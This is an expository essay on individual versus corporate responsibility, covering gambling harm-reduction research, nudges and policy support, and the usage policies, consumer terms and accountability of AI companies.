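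Shaffer, Ladouceur and Blaszczynski, who proposed the Reno model, reply that their critics have misread them. In *Gambling Control and Public Health* (2020), they point out that the 2004 paper named operators, governments, health services and community groups as responsible parties alongside consumers. They say that accurate information is necessary but not sufficient for an informed choice. Abbott (2020), who examined their defence, reports that they regard the charge that the model ignores corporate causes of harm as misleading and driven by personal and anti-gambling views. They have also said that critics should pay at least as much attention to the governments that license the products as to the companies that sell them.

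The authors have a good defence of the text of the 2004 paper, but the critics have a stronger case about how the industry used it. Before the paper was published, the Australian Gaming Council cited it in a submission to a regulator in New South Wales. In the same submission, the council argued against mandatory measures such as slower machines and compulsory breaks, saying that problem gamblers "are best served by seeking professional service". It wanted future research to focus on informed choice, early intervention and help for people already in trouble.

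The model's effect on policy is less clear. *Much Ado About Nothing?*, a review of what gambling venue staff do to prevent harm, says that many countries based their responsible gambling strategies on the model, and finds little evidence that the staff measures work. Other researchers who agree with much of the critique doubt that the model had so much influence, since governments that depend on gambling taxes needed little persuasion. In *The Gambling Establishment and the Exercise of Power*, Orford offers an explanation that doesn't require a conspiracy: a respected academic model helps make an existing arrangement look natural, and people who benefit from the arrangement have no reason to question it.

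### Experiments on gambling slogans

The Reno Model depends on players receiving clear information, and operators have not always provided it. British rules require online gambling companies to publish warning labels about the odds of their games. Newall, Walasek and colleagues (2022), in *Nudge versus sludge in gambling warning labels*, found that the companies overwhelmingly complied in ways that made the labels less useful, such as wording the information confusingly, showing it in small type and putting it on obscure help screens.

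The companies gave far more prominence to their own slogan, "When the fun stops, stop", which they displayed in betting shop windows, on websites and in television advertisements from 2014 to 2021. The campaign was run by the Senet Group, an industry body. *When the Fun Stops, Stop* (Van Schalkwyk et al., 2021) found that the group had explained the slogan in several ways, including as advice to call it a day and as a warning about betting more than one can afford. Critics also objected to the emphasis on fun, since somebody chasing losses may have stopped having fun long before.

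*Impact of the “when the fun stops, stop” gambling message* (Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) tested the slogan in three online experiments with British adults who already gambled. Participants received money to bet with and kept any winnings and whatever they did not bet. A computer randomly chose who saw the message. In October 2021 most of the industry switched to a new slogan, "Take time to think", which *Evaluation of the “take time to think” safer gambling message* (Newall, Hayes and colleagues) also tested.

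| Slogan | Participants | Game | Result compared with no slogan |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the fun stops, stop | 506 | Football bets | Accepted 41.3% of bets, against 37.8%; not statistically significant |
| When the fun stops, stop | 1,500 | Online roulette | Yellow version: bet 3.64% more of the available funds; black-and-white version: no credible difference |
| When the fun stops, stop | 1,003 | Football bets | No credible difference |
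| Take time to think | 2,278 | Online roulette | No credible difference on any of four measures |

None of the experiments found that a slogan protected anyone. The yellow version may have made people bet slightly more, but the plausible effects ranged from zero to about 7%, which is too uncertain to conclude that the slogan backfired.

The experiment on the second slogan, "Take time to think", gave it an especially good chance to work. Each participant earned £5 by typing in distorted letters, so that the money would feel like their own, and could then bet up to £2 on each spin of the wheel. One group saw the slogan on the screen throughout. Another group also had to close a pop-up with the same words before playing. Neither version had a credible effect on the share of the money that people bet, how fast they played, how many spins they made or whether they asked for information about a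 gambling helpline.

The study had a 79% chance of detecting a change of six percentage points in the share of money bet, so it could easily have missed a change of one or two points. An effect that small might still matter across millions of gamblers, since a slogan costs almost nothing. Most sessions also lasted only a few minutes, with stakes of a few pounds. People who see a message every week for years could react differently, although other research suggests they mostly learn to ignore it.

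The form of a message affects whether people remember it. *A Critical Review of the Harm-Minimisation Tools Available for Electronic Gambling* describes an experiment with 92 students in which 83% recalled a pop-up message unprompted, compared with 15.6% for a static sign. Changing behaviour is harder. In another study it describes, messages correcting mistaken beliefs about a gambling machine reduced those beliefs among 40 students but did not change how they gambled.

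Operators also make longer television advertisements about safer gambling, which typically tell viewers about tools such as deposit limits. In *Not always as advertised*, Newall, Weiss-Cohen and colleagues showed 2,741 British online gamblers a 30-second advertisement and asked about their urge to gamble immediately before and after. Those who watched an operator's safer gambling advertisement reported a stronger urge to gamble than those who watched advertisements for products such as furniture or instant coffee. Conventional gambling advertisements with offers such as free bets had an effect in the same direction. Newall and colleagues had expected safer gambling advertisements to have this effect because operators use the same branding and colours in both kinds.

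The charity GambleAware did better with a campaign in which people described what gambling had done to them. Viewers of those advertisements reported less urge to gamble than the comparison group. The experiment measured this urge a minute after the advertisement; it did not measure actual betting or show how long the effect lasts. Still, the contrast suggests that the operators could have made better advertisements. GambleAware depended on voluntary donations from the industry, so industry-funded messages are not always useless.

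### Limits on deposits and stakes

A deposit limit caps what a customer can pay into an account in a day, week or month. Trials run with gambling companies have found that messages can persuade more people to set one. Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) randomly prompted some of 4,328 Finnish online gamblers to set a deposit limit of any size. The prompts led more people to set limits but did not reduce their losses. A customer can choose a limit too high to matter, and can open an account with another company after reaching it.

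A maximum stake works without any decision by the player. Suppose a machine keeps 10% of what people bet and allows 600 spins an hour. Someone who bets A$10 a spin stakes A$6,000 in an hour and loses A$600 on average. With a maximum of A$1 a spin, the average loss cannot exceed A$60 an hour, even if the player is tired, drunk or unable to stop. The player can still stay longer or gamble elsewhere, so the maximum stake limits the average rate of loss but not the total.

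In 2010 the Productivity Commission recommended limiting gaming machine bets to A$1 a press and having players commit in advance to how much time and money they would spend. Hancock and Smith report that governments adopted neither proposal. Some evidence from the state of Victoria suggests that such changes would have helped. Revenue from its gaming machines fell more after the state reduced bet limits, removed cash machines from venues and banned smoking than after measures that the venues ran themselves. Revenue is an imperfect guide to harm, though, and the state made several changes within a few years, so their effects are hard to separate.

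Researchers can also influence a debate by choosing which limits to compare. British campaigners wanted a maximum stake of £2 on the roulette-style machines in betting shops. A trade association for gaming machines funded research in which Collins, one of the later Reno authors, and colleagues compared the effects of £10 and £50 stakes instead. Hancock and Smith suspect that the association hoped to raise the stakes on its members' machines to £10. The government cut the maximum stake on the betting-shop machines from £100 to £2 in 2019.

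### The Lancet commission and recent rules

In October 2024, the Lancet Public Health Commission on gambling, an international group of experts, estimated that some 450 million adults worldwide have at least one symptom or harmful consequence of gambling, and that about 80 million have a gambling disorder or problematic gambling. Many of the underlying national surveys are old or incomplete, so these figures are best read as orders of magnitude. The commissioners argued that governments had concentrated too much on individual gamblers and too little on the products and the companies that sell them. Their recommendations listed in Harvard Kennedy School's *Legalized gambling exploding globally* include independent regulators, mandatory limits on gambling, less marketing, and research and treatment that do not rely on industry money.

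Great Britain has since moved some way in this direction. In April 2025 it capped stakes on online slot games at £5 a spin, and in May it set a lower cap of £2 for players aged 18 to 24. The lower cap reflects a judgement that younger adults are less able to protect themselves, which could not be put into effect through a slogan. Also in April 2025, a compulsory levy replaced operators' voluntary donations for research, prevention and treatment, so companies can no longer decide how much to give or which projects to support.

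Another new rule, in force since the end of October 2025, requires online operators to ask customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit. Customers can still refuse or choose a very large limit. The Finnish trial gives little reason to expect this alone to reduce losses, although a clear prompt may help people who already want a limit but would not have looked for one.

Advertising has changed least. Belgium and Spain restricted it by law, but the British government declined to do so in 2023, and its policy paper cited the industry's voluntary measures as a reason. These included safer gambling advertisements, which nobody had independently tested at the time. The paper also welcomed a decision by the Premier League, the top division of English football, to stop gambling companies from sponsoring the front of players' shirts from August 2026. Newall and colleagues note that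 an average match in the 2023–24 season displayed about 1,500 gambling logos. The ban would have removed only 7% of them, because most were on pitch-side boards and in other places it does not cover.

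## The public health critique of individual responsibility, and its critics

Many public health researchers think that governments often accept an industry's own campaigns, such as the British safer gambling advertisements, as a reason not to regulate. They also think that appeals to individual responsibility can do harm even when the advice is sound.

1. Companies shape the conditions in which people choose, through the design, price and advertising of their products and through their influence on the law.
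2. Messages that ask individuals to behave differently usually change little.
3. Attention to individuals weakens public support for measures that would change those conditions.
4. Governments should therefore put changes to products, prices and rules first, and distrust companies that offer messages instead.

The experiments on gambling slogans are good evidence that some messages have little effect. But an ineffective slogan only wastes money unless it also hinders better measures. The critique therefore depends heavily on its claim about public support, which is also its most disputed claim.

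### How companies affect health

Researchers use the term "commercial determinants of health" for the ways companies' products and conduct affect public health. Ilona Kickbusch and two colleagues, who helped popularize the term in 2016, applied it to the strategies companies use to promote products and choices that damage health. A 2023 series in *The Lancet* defined it more broadly to include the good that companies do. The broader definition suits a comparison between industries better because it leaves open whether a particular company does harm.

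Madureira Lima and Galea sort corporate practices by what they influence: politics, people's preferences, scientific knowledge or the legal system. They add a group of practices that break the law, such as bribery and price fixing. The political practices include lobbying, where companies can usually outspend everyone else. In 2015 the European Union's register listed 177 full-time lobbyists working on medicines for the pharmaceutical industry, and 48 for civil society groups.

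Appeals to personal responsibility belong to the category of preferences, and the main example is the car industry, which long avoided stricter regulation by blaming drivers rather than vehicles or roads. Car makers used this argument in debates over speed limits, drink-driving, seat belts and airbags. Drivers cause many crashes, and drink-driving laws rightly hold them to account. But an airbag reduces injuries no matter who caused the crash, and the manufacturer can install one far more cheaply than the owner can.

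Madureira Lima and Galea caution that most corporate action is legal and socially acceptable. Their list of corporate practices includes both funding research and bribery, so an AI company that does something on it is not necessarily doing anything wrong.

### Individual-level and system-level measures

The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein spent about two decades looking for ways to help people save more, lose weight and use less energy. In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2023), they argue that they and much of their field had been working on the wrong problem. An individual-level measure (the "i-frame"), such as a calorie label, helps people choose better under the existing rules, while a system-level measure (the "s-frame"), such as a sugar tax, changes the rules.

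Many of the individual-level measures they mean are nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. One review covered all 126 trials, involving 23 million participants, run by two large American nudge units. The nudges changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The reviewers attributed about 70% of the gap to journals' preference for striking results.

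Chater and Loewenstein also cite the history of retirement saving. Australians once had less saved for retirement than Americans. Australia then made contributions compulsory and banned most early withdrawals, and it is now among the countries best prepared for retirement. Nobody has shown that Australians became more patient over that period. The comparison is good evidence that rules can matter more than character, but it doesn't show which rules would work for obesity or chatbots.

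Chater and Loewenstein describe companies paying for appeals to individuals while lobbying against rules. The oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint, and nearly 300,000 people completed its online calculator in 2004. In their view, executives act this way because they work within a system that all but requires them to promote their companies' interests, not because they are greedy.

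Some critics find the distinction between the two kinds of measure unclear. In *Where next for behavioral public policy?*, a response to 33 commentaries, Chater and Loewenstein (2023) reply that the same measure can be either kind, depending on whose choices are in question. A ban on displaying cigarettes in shops only nudges smokers, who can still buy them, but it changes the rules for shopkeepers. Chater and Loewenstein also agree that governments need both kinds, but they object to offering a weak measure as an alternative to a strong one.

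### Does a small measure reduce support for a large one?

Chater and Loewenstein rely partly on six experiments that Loewenstein published with David Hagmann and Emily Ho in 2019. Participants decided whether to introduce a carbon tax. Some could also choose a nudge that would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out. Other experiments varied the order in which people considered the tax and the nudge, or used a tax and a nudge about retirement.

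| Participants in the experiment | Tax | Nudge | Support with the tax alone or first | Support with the nudge available or first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Carbon | Green energy | 70% | 55% |
| 802 | Carbon, described as costly | Green energy | 45% | 26% |
| The same 802 | Carbon, described as costly | Retirement saving | 44% | 44% |
| 1,208 | Carbon | Green energy | 61% | 43% |
| The same 1,208 | Social security | Retirement saving | 59% | 41% |
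| 641 public policy graduates | Carbon | Green energy | 76% | 59% |
| The same 641 | Social security | Retirement saving | 64% | 54% (not statistically significant) |

A retirement nudge did not reduce support for the carbon tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. They seem to have thought that the green energy nudge would be enough. In most of the experiments they rated it at least as effective as the tax, although it is far less effective. In the last experiment, support for the tax was 60% among people who considered the nudge first, but 72% among those who also learned how little the nudge would achieve. Support for the nudge itself barely changed.

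The size of the effect varied. In an experiment with 800 people, support fell by about eight points under each of two descriptions of the tax, and neither fall was statistically significant. All the choices were hypothetical, and a government scheme that switches people's electricity contracts is quite different from a company telling its customers to be careful.

Other studies have tested whether taking individual action makes people less willing to support a policy. Werfel found in 2017 that Japanese households asked to report their energy-saving actions were then less supportive of a carbon tax. According to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*, people in additional surveys who had done one easy thing, such as recycling, were also less inclined to support the tax, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *From plastic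 bottle recycling to policy support*, Truelove, Yeung and colleagues (2016) had some of 283 American students recycle a water bottle and others throw one away. Among Democrats, they found evidence that recycling reduced support for a campus environmental fund.

Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, tested when this happens. They analysed answers from 3,182 Americans about a proposed carbon tax in their own state. Some participants first ticked off their energy-saving actions, some also wrote about how these related to their values, and others did neither. The description of the tax stressed either the cost to individuals, about $60 a month, or the cost to industry. Across the two studies, thinking about one's own behaviour reduced support only when the description stressed the cost to individuals and people had not connected their actions to their values. When people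 did make that connection, support rose.

Weber had earlier proposed one of the mechanisms Chater and Loewenstein cite: people who have taken one step against a danger worry less and want less done about it. The newer results suggest that another mechanism can counteract this one. The Institute for Public Relations' *Does Personal Climate Change Mitigation Behavior Influence Collective Behavior* summarizes three American surveys by Lacroix and colleagues, in which reminders of past actions made people feel that they had done enough, but also that they were environmentalists.

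Cass Sunstein, who helped popularize nudges and has worked in the White House, said that he had never seen a nudge weaken support for a stronger policy. He dismissed the survey experiments as "unreliable non-evidence". Chater and Loewenstein replied that other senior policymakers had told them of such cases. Other critics cited England's charge for plastic bags, which increased support for further charges on plastic. That example is weak support for their case, because a compulsory charge is itself a system-level measure.

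A review of many studies, which Chater and Loewenstein cite, found that environmentally friendly behaviour only slightly reduced support for policies. Raimi (2021), in *How to encourage pro-environmental behaviors without crowding out public support*, agrees that the effects are often small, and thinks campaigners can avoid them by being honest about how much a behaviour achieves and presenting it as part of a larger goal. Raimi also notes that appeals to save money are more likely than appeals to protect the environment to reduce support for climate policy.

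People's political support is hard to move very far in either direction. For *Collective Evidence on Behavioral Interventions Targeting Carbon Pricing Support*, Schwaiger, Holzknecht and colleagues (2025) had 55 research teams each design a way to raise support for carbon pricing, and tested the designs on more than 20,000 American adults. Many of the outcomes were real actions, such as donating money or signing a petition. The average effect was positive but very small, and smaller than the teams had expected. The trials did not test whether nudges displace taxes, but they give reason to doubt that an 18-point drop in a hypothetical vote would carry over to real politics.

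Individual measures therefore weaken support for rules in some circumstances, but the claim that they generally do so is probably exaggerated. The danger seems greatest when people believe that the individual measure is enough. The criticism applies less to a company that admits its warnings will prevent few injuries than to one that presents them as the solution.

### Levy's argument against blame

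Levy (2018), in *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, draws the more radical conclusion that people should not be blamed for illnesses caused by how they live, even though they may turn out to be responsible. On a standard account, people are morally responsible for an action if they knew what they were doing and could have responded to reasons against it. Many people who overeat meet both conditions, since they know that they eat too much and would stop buying chocolate if its price quadrupled. But philosophers disagree about whether these conditions are enough, and some think responsibility also requires a kind of free will that nobody may have. Levy concludes only that nobody can be highly confident that people are responsible. This doubt is a reason not to blame them if blame also does harm.

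The evidence of harm comes mainly from an American survey on childhood obesity by Wolfson and colleagues. People who blamed parents more than schools, governments or companies were less likely to support a tax on sugary food, restrictions on advertising to children or lawsuits against food companies. They did support compulsory exercise in schools. Levy suggests that people are willing to impose burdens only on those they hold responsible. The survey cannot establish that blaming parents caused the opposition, because people who already dislike taxes and lawsuits may prefer to blame parents.

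Blaming one party need not excuse another. If two assassins each fire a fatal shot at a mayor, both are fully responsible. But Levy argues that people tend to treat responsibility as a fixed quantity and give most of it to whoever stands out against conditions they regard as normal. People say that lightning caused a fire and forget the oxygen, because oxygen is always there. Similarly, they notice the person who eats the food and overlook the companies that made it cheap and tempting.

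Doubts about free will apply to executives as much as to their customers, so they cannot justify moving blame from one group to the other. A government that accepts these doubts can still tax sugar on the grounds that the tax works, without first deciding who is at fault, although Levy admits that trials of sugar taxes have had mixed results. Levy also confines the argument to people's own health and leaves criminal justice aside, so it does not excuse a fraudster who clones someone's voice.

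### The case for leaving people responsible

Adults have a right to make many of their own decisions, including bad ones. Several commentators on Chater and Loewenstein therefore objected to rules about behaviour that mainly affects the person concerned. Chater and Loewenstein accept the need for caution, but point out that companies already design slot machines and processed foods to steer people's choices. They want voters to decide how to balance protection and freedom.

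This answer shows that people are not necessarily free from interference when the government does not interfere. It does not justify any particular rule, since a majority can vote to treat other adults like children. Respect for autonomy is a strong objection to banning something that informed adults want, but a weak one to making a company repair a defect, because no customer chose the defect.

Rules can also fail the people they are meant to help. In a commentary on Chater and Loewenstein's paper, Bingley and colleagues describe the Australian government's 2007 intervention in Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory, which restricted what people could buy and left many feeling powerless. In another commentary, Johnson and Dana warn that a bad nudge wastes resources but "poor regulation can lay waste to us all". Chater and Loewenstein reply that the worst regulations are those that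 powerful companies have shaped for themselves. This supports keeping companies from writing the rules, but it also gives us reason to expect that some rules will be bad.

Responsibility may be worth keeping as a norm because it helps people to change. Levy concedes that holding people responsible could help them develop and sustain control over their lives. People who believe they can't drink less have little reason to try. The philosopher Hanna Pickard has argued that clinicians can treat people with addictions as capable of choosing without blaming them for what they chose. This approach keeps the useful part of responsibility and leaves out the blame, which companies exploit in court.

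Restrictions also burden people who were never in danger. In 2003 Loewenstein and four colleagues proposed judging a rule by whether it greatly helps people who make mistakes and does little harm to everyone else. For example, an app might have 100 users, five of whom use it so heavily that each suffers $50 of harm a year. A compulsory pause annoys every user by the equivalent of $1. If it prevents all the harm, it saves $250 at a cost of $100. If it works for only one of the five heavy users, it saves $50 and is not worth having. A restriction can therefore fail this test because it doesn't work well enough, which is also why slogans fail.

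Another complaint is that campaigners now compare every industry with tobacco. In 2014 Simon Capewell, of the British group Action on Sugar, called sugar "the new tobacco". Chater and Loewenstein find much the same corporate tactics among companies that sell food, fuel, pensions, plastic packaging and guns. Sunstein called their account a conspiracy theory, which is unfair, because companies can pursue the same interest without conspiring. But if cigarette makers and pension providers use the same tactics, those tactics cannot show how dangerous a product is. Cigarettes kill about half of the people who keep smoking them, whereas pensions are useful even when the provider gives self-serving advice. A comparison with tobacco therefore needs evidence about the product and what its makers knew.

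### Applying the critique to AI

Maitra and colleagues apply the full critique to AI. They argue that discussion of AI's harms focuses so much on the morals of individual users that laws and product design get too little attention. Their examples include students accused of cheating, fans who criticized Taylor Swift over the alleged use of AI in a music video, and people told to save energy by not thanking chatbots.

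Several of their factual claims rest on evidence about AI. They cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented news content 45% of the time, which shows that users face more errors than they are likely to catch. They also cite a finding that nearly half of American workers hide their use of AI to avoid being judged. This shows that people feel ashamed of using AI, but not that companies encouraged the shame. Companies that sell AI want people to use it at work. Most of the criticism of users in these examples comes from teachers, colleagues and fans, whereas cigarette companies themselves blamed smokers.

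An error weakens Maitra and colleagues' energy example. Altman wrote that the tens of millions of dollars that politeness to AI cost were "well spent", but they report that he described it as a waste of money and computing power. Their stronger points are that chatbots suggest follow-up questions, which encourage people to use more energy, and that developers could make their systems more efficient. Users save very little energy by comparison when they leave out "thank you".

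Maitra and colleagues also object to Altman's explanation for relaxing ChatGPT's restrictions and allowing erotica for verified adults. Altman said that the earlier limits had protected people with mental health problems but had made the product less useful to many users who had none. Maitra and colleagues see this as blaming users. His explanation can equally be read as the argument about burdens on people who were never in danger, and whether that argument succeeds depends on how well the company can identify and protect those who are.

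Their central claim, that moral criticism of users crowds out political action, rests on analogy. They support it with studies of public debate about climate change and with a philosopher's example, the campaign against slavery, which they say achieved more by demanding abolition than by asking owners to free their slaves. They cite no experiment on AI, though one would be easy to run. Researchers could show half the participants a message about using chatbots responsibly, then ask all of them whether developers should be liable for harm their products cause.

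The closest evidence on AI is the mock-jury experiment by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, in which some blame moved from an AI system to the victim or the user. The jurors had to divide a fixed total of blame, as real juries do under comparative fault. Levy's two assassins can both be fully responsible for a death, but in such a trial any fault the jury assigns to the user leaves less to assign to the company.

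## Acceptable-use policies and terms of service of AI companies

When a jury divides blame between an AI company and a user, the company can point to duties that the user accepted on opening an account. Most of these duties come from two documents. The terms of service are the general contract, which covers matters such as age, payment and lawsuits. The acceptable-use policy lists prohibited uses of the model, and the terms make it binding. Some rules forbid acts that only a user can choose to commit, such as fraud, while others make the user bear the risk of the product's mistakes.

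### What the policies forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, forbid threats, fraud, weapons development, malicious hacking, academic dishonesty, "real money gambling" and facial recognition databases built without people's consent. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which covers its Claude models, took effect on 12 November 2026. It bans most of the same things but differs on sexual content and political campaigning. Anthropic forbids all sexually explicit content, while OpenAI has no general ban on erotica but forbids sexual violence, intimate images made without consent and anything that sexualizes minors. OpenAI forbids political campaigning. Anthropic has just dropped its blanket ban on using Claude to target voters with personalized messages, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026).

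Anthropic's policy applies to everyone who submits anything to its models, so its "users" include hospitals and banks that build Claude into their own services as well as people chatting at home. The policy places the heaviest duties on these organizations. If Claude recommends a diagnosis, rejecting a tenant or changing someone's pay, a qualified person must review the recommendation and have the authority to change it. The organization must also tell the person affected that AI was involved. Where Claude controls machinery that could hurt people, the equipment must enforce limits on speed or force independently of the model.

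A hospital can meet these requirements far more easily than a patient could. The rule about machinery uses a contract to require a design change. The rule about reviewers is harder to judge. Anthropic states that the qualified person "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. That is fair to a doctor who can recognize a bad recommendation, but Segal's objection applies to errors that no single doctor would see often enough to notice.

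Some of the bans mainly protect the companies. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lets customers freely use a model's outputs to train other models. OpenAI justifies this on safety grounds, saying that such training can pass on a model's capabilities without its safeguards. But its ban covers only models meant as "alternatives to or substitutes for" its own, and a model with poor safeguards is just as dangerous whether or not it competes with OpenAI's.

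### The consumer contract

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) took effect on 1 January 2026 and apply to individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI has a separate version for those regions.

| Matter | Rule in OpenAI's consumer terms |
|---|---|
| Age | At least 13, with a parent's or guardian's permission under 18 |
| Content | The user is responsible for what the model produces as well as for what the user types |
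| Accuracy | The user "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before using or sharing it |
| Risk | OpenAI provides the service "as is", and any use of its output is at the user's "sole risk" |
| Compensation | At most $100 or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater, and nothing for indirect losses |
| Disputes | Arbitration, with no jury and no class action |
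| Indemnity | Businesses and organizations must cover OpenAI's costs if outsiders sue over their use; individuals need not |

Other companies differ on some of these points. Anthropic sets a minimum age of 18 for consumers. SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, makes the chatbot Grok. Its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on 12 October, send disputes to courts in two Texas counties and use arbitration only if that clause is unenforceable. Users also give up the right to take part in class actions.

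In arbitration, a private decision-maker replaces the court, and the result is usually final. OpenAI's terms help customers in some ways by letting them opt out within 30 days of opening an account, take small claims to court, and attend by video. OpenAI also will not seek its legal fees from them unless the arbitrator finds the claim frivolous. The ban on class actions matters more than these features, because few people will pursue a company alone over a small loss. Few of the Florida smokers who had to sue one at a time ever reached court, and chatbot users who accept a class-action waiver must also bring their claims individually.

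One clause in OpenAI's terms is so broad that many ordinary customers probably break it. It forbids them to use output about a person in ways that could affect that person's legal position or material interests, and its examples include medical and housing decisions. Read literally, it forbids a woman to ask ChatGPT about her father's medicines and act on the answer. OpenAI seems very unlikely to close her account for this, but if the answer is wrong and her father is hurt, she is the one who broke the contract.

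### Better terms for businesses

In March 2023, OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023) applied to both ordinary users and software developers. OpenAI now has separate terms for businesses, as do Anthropic and SpaceXSI. Anthropic's consumer terms cover its Free, Pro and Max plans, while its commercial terms cover workplace plans and direct access for developers.

The most valuable difference concerns copyright. In late 2023 Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to defend paying business customers against claims that a model's output infringed copyright, and to pay their resulting losses and legal costs (an indemnity). Microsoft's promise covered only customers who used the filters built into its products. OpenAI's covered the corporate version of ChatGPT and developers who built on its models, but not people with an ordinary ChatGPT account.

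It makes sense for the developer to carry this risk, because it chose the training data and a customer can't easily tell whether a paragraph or picture copies something in that data. The same reasoning applies to a student with a personal account, who is even less able to tell. Businesses get the indemnity because their lawyers ask for it and they can buy from a competitor. The indemnities show that developers can afford to take responsibility for at least some of what their models produce when the customer is valuable enough to them.

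### Klyman's survey of 30 developers

Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, made the first broad comparison of these policies. Foundation models are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. Klyman reviewed 30 developers' policies line by line, as they stood in April 2024, and listed 127 distinct uses that at least one of them prohibited. Anthropic's policy prohibited 69 of these uses, OpenAI's 46 and Meta's 44, while that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates prohibited six.

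| Prohibited topic | Policies that named it, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Misinformation or disinformation | 26 |
| Harassment or abuse | 26 |
| Violations of privacy | 21 |
| Discrimination | 21 |
| Harm to children, including sexual abuse material | 21 |
| Political content | 9 |
| Medical advice | 8 |
| Weapons | 7 |
| Surveillance | 7 |
| Eating disorders | 4 |

These counts exaggerate the gaps, because Klyman counted a prohibition only if its wording closely matched an entry on the list, and all 30 policies also forbade illegal content in general. Developers named misinformation more often than child sexual abuse material, and Klyman suggests that some of them may care more about politics and reputation than about harm. The general ban weakens this inference, because it already covers abuse material, which is illegal. Most false statements are legal, so a developer has to name them to forbid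 them.

The differences between policies still make the rules harder to enforce and keep track of. Amazon's cloud service distributes models from many developers. Klyman compared policies on each of the 127 entries and found that Anthropic's agreed with those of the other developers on Amazon's service less than 60% of the time. Amazon would have to enforce several quite different sets of rules, and Klyman found little evidence that distributors were trying to do so. People who use three or four AI products in a day are even less likely to know which rules apply to each.

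Klyman mainly criticizes the policies for shifting responsibility for risky uses from the developer or deployer to the user, who is often badly placed to carry it. A ban on self-harm content is reasonable for somebody who wants to spread it online, but makes little sense for a person in despair who turns to a chatbot for help. Klyman also expects the policies to restrain companies, which fear lawsuits, but to have little effect on the average individual.

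The example of the person in despair is convincing, because a contract cannot give someone in that state the judgement the clause depends on. The criticism does not apply to the whole list, though. Only the user can decide not to commit fraud, and more than 40 of the 127 entries concern content that may be illegal anyway. Klyman also describes how companies write the policies without input from users, and mostly to reduce their own legal, political and reputational risks. Corporate customers can negotiate changes, but individuals have to accept the terms or not use the service.

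### Licences for models that anyone can download

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it beyond the developer's control. Developers of such models often attach a behavioural-use licence, a copyright licence that permits use of the model only if the user avoids certain purposes. BigScience, an international research group, released its language model BLOOM under such a licence, and Meta did the same with Llama 2. By 2024, more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face carried Meta's licence.

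These licences are hard to enforce. Klyman notes that nobody is sure whether copyright protects a trained model, and if it doesn't, a copyright licence may have no force. Developers also can't see how people use models on their own computers. One legal critic whom Klyman cites argues that people who pass a model on have no duty to enforce the restrictions against the recipient, and that the developer cannot sue the recipient either. Even so, developers of open-weight models prohibited an average of 24.5 uses, compared with 20 for other developers. Among Klyman's explanations is that a ban places little burden on a developer that will never have to enforce it.

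Meta's Llama licences also required users to "indemnify and hold harmless Meta" against claims by third parties over their use of the model. A student who built a small app on Llama would in principle have owed Meta its legal costs if someone sued it over the app. OpenAI's consumer terms, by contrast, require an indemnity only from organizations. One argument for Meta's requirement is that it cannot supervise how people use a model they have downloaded. But Meta trained the model and chose to release it, so some of the claims could arise from its own decisions.

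### Changes since 2024

Klyman found only four developers that named eating disorders in their policies. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them, but both now forbid promoting eating disorders. OpenAI has also narrowed its rule on professional advice. In October 2025, its *Usage policies* banned "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement. They now ban "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others. The new wording applies more clearly to a company that sells a legal chatbot and less clearly to a person with a legal problem.

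Anthropic has moved more responsibility onto business customers. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* of 2025 limited the requirements for high-risk uses to outputs that consumers see, which left out dealings between businesses. The 2026 policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude for high-risk recommendations, so an employer that ranks job applicants with Claude must now have a qualified person review the ranking. The policy partly exempts favourable decisions, which focuses human review on decisions where a mistake would hurt somebody. For example, an insurer may pay a claim on Claude's recommendation without human review, but may not refuse one.

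In OpenAI's early years, developers had to wait for its approval before launching applications built on its models. The change log at the foot of OpenAI's policy shows that it dropped this requirement in October 2022. On 9 November, three weeks before it launched ChatGPT, it also stopped requiring developers to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations instead. Prior approval could hardly have kept up with the number of applications that followed, but it stopped some harmful products before anyone used them, whereas monitoring starts once they are running.

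Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has again required approval for some customers: services that give other people direct access to its models, and police, intelligence and national security users. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026) reports that approved services must apply protections that meet OpenAI's standards and investigate suspected misuse. OpenAI is asking these intermediaries to do some of the work that Klyman found distributors neglecting.

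### Promises, documents and chatbots' answers

AI companies' terms list the customer's duties in detail, but the companies' own duties are harder to find. Aaronson and Moreno (2026), in *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, looked for them at OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They read the companies' websites, terms and the technical documents that accompany the models. In December 2025 they also asked an older and a newer chatbot from each company five questions on topics such as self-harm, abuse and personal data.

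None of the four companies named a person accountable for responsible AI. The technical documents contained little about how developers protect individual users, and Aaronson and Moreno could not connect the rules in the terms of use to how the companies trained their models. OpenAI and Google described more safeguards than the other two. xAI's documents mainly covered preventing severe, large-scale harm and gave little detail about individuals.

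The chatbots' answers were more detailed than the documents but not always reliable. According to GPT-4o, the older of the two OpenAI models, OpenAI does not train on conversations unless users opt in. According to GPT-5, it may do so unless users opt out, which agrees with OpenAI's terms. All four companies leave it to users to object to such training, and according to DeepSeek's newer chatbot, this requires an email. The newer models' answers also tended to place responsibility on the people and organizations that build and run AI systems. Grok 4's answers described a "shared responsibility model" that gives duties to developers, deployers and users.

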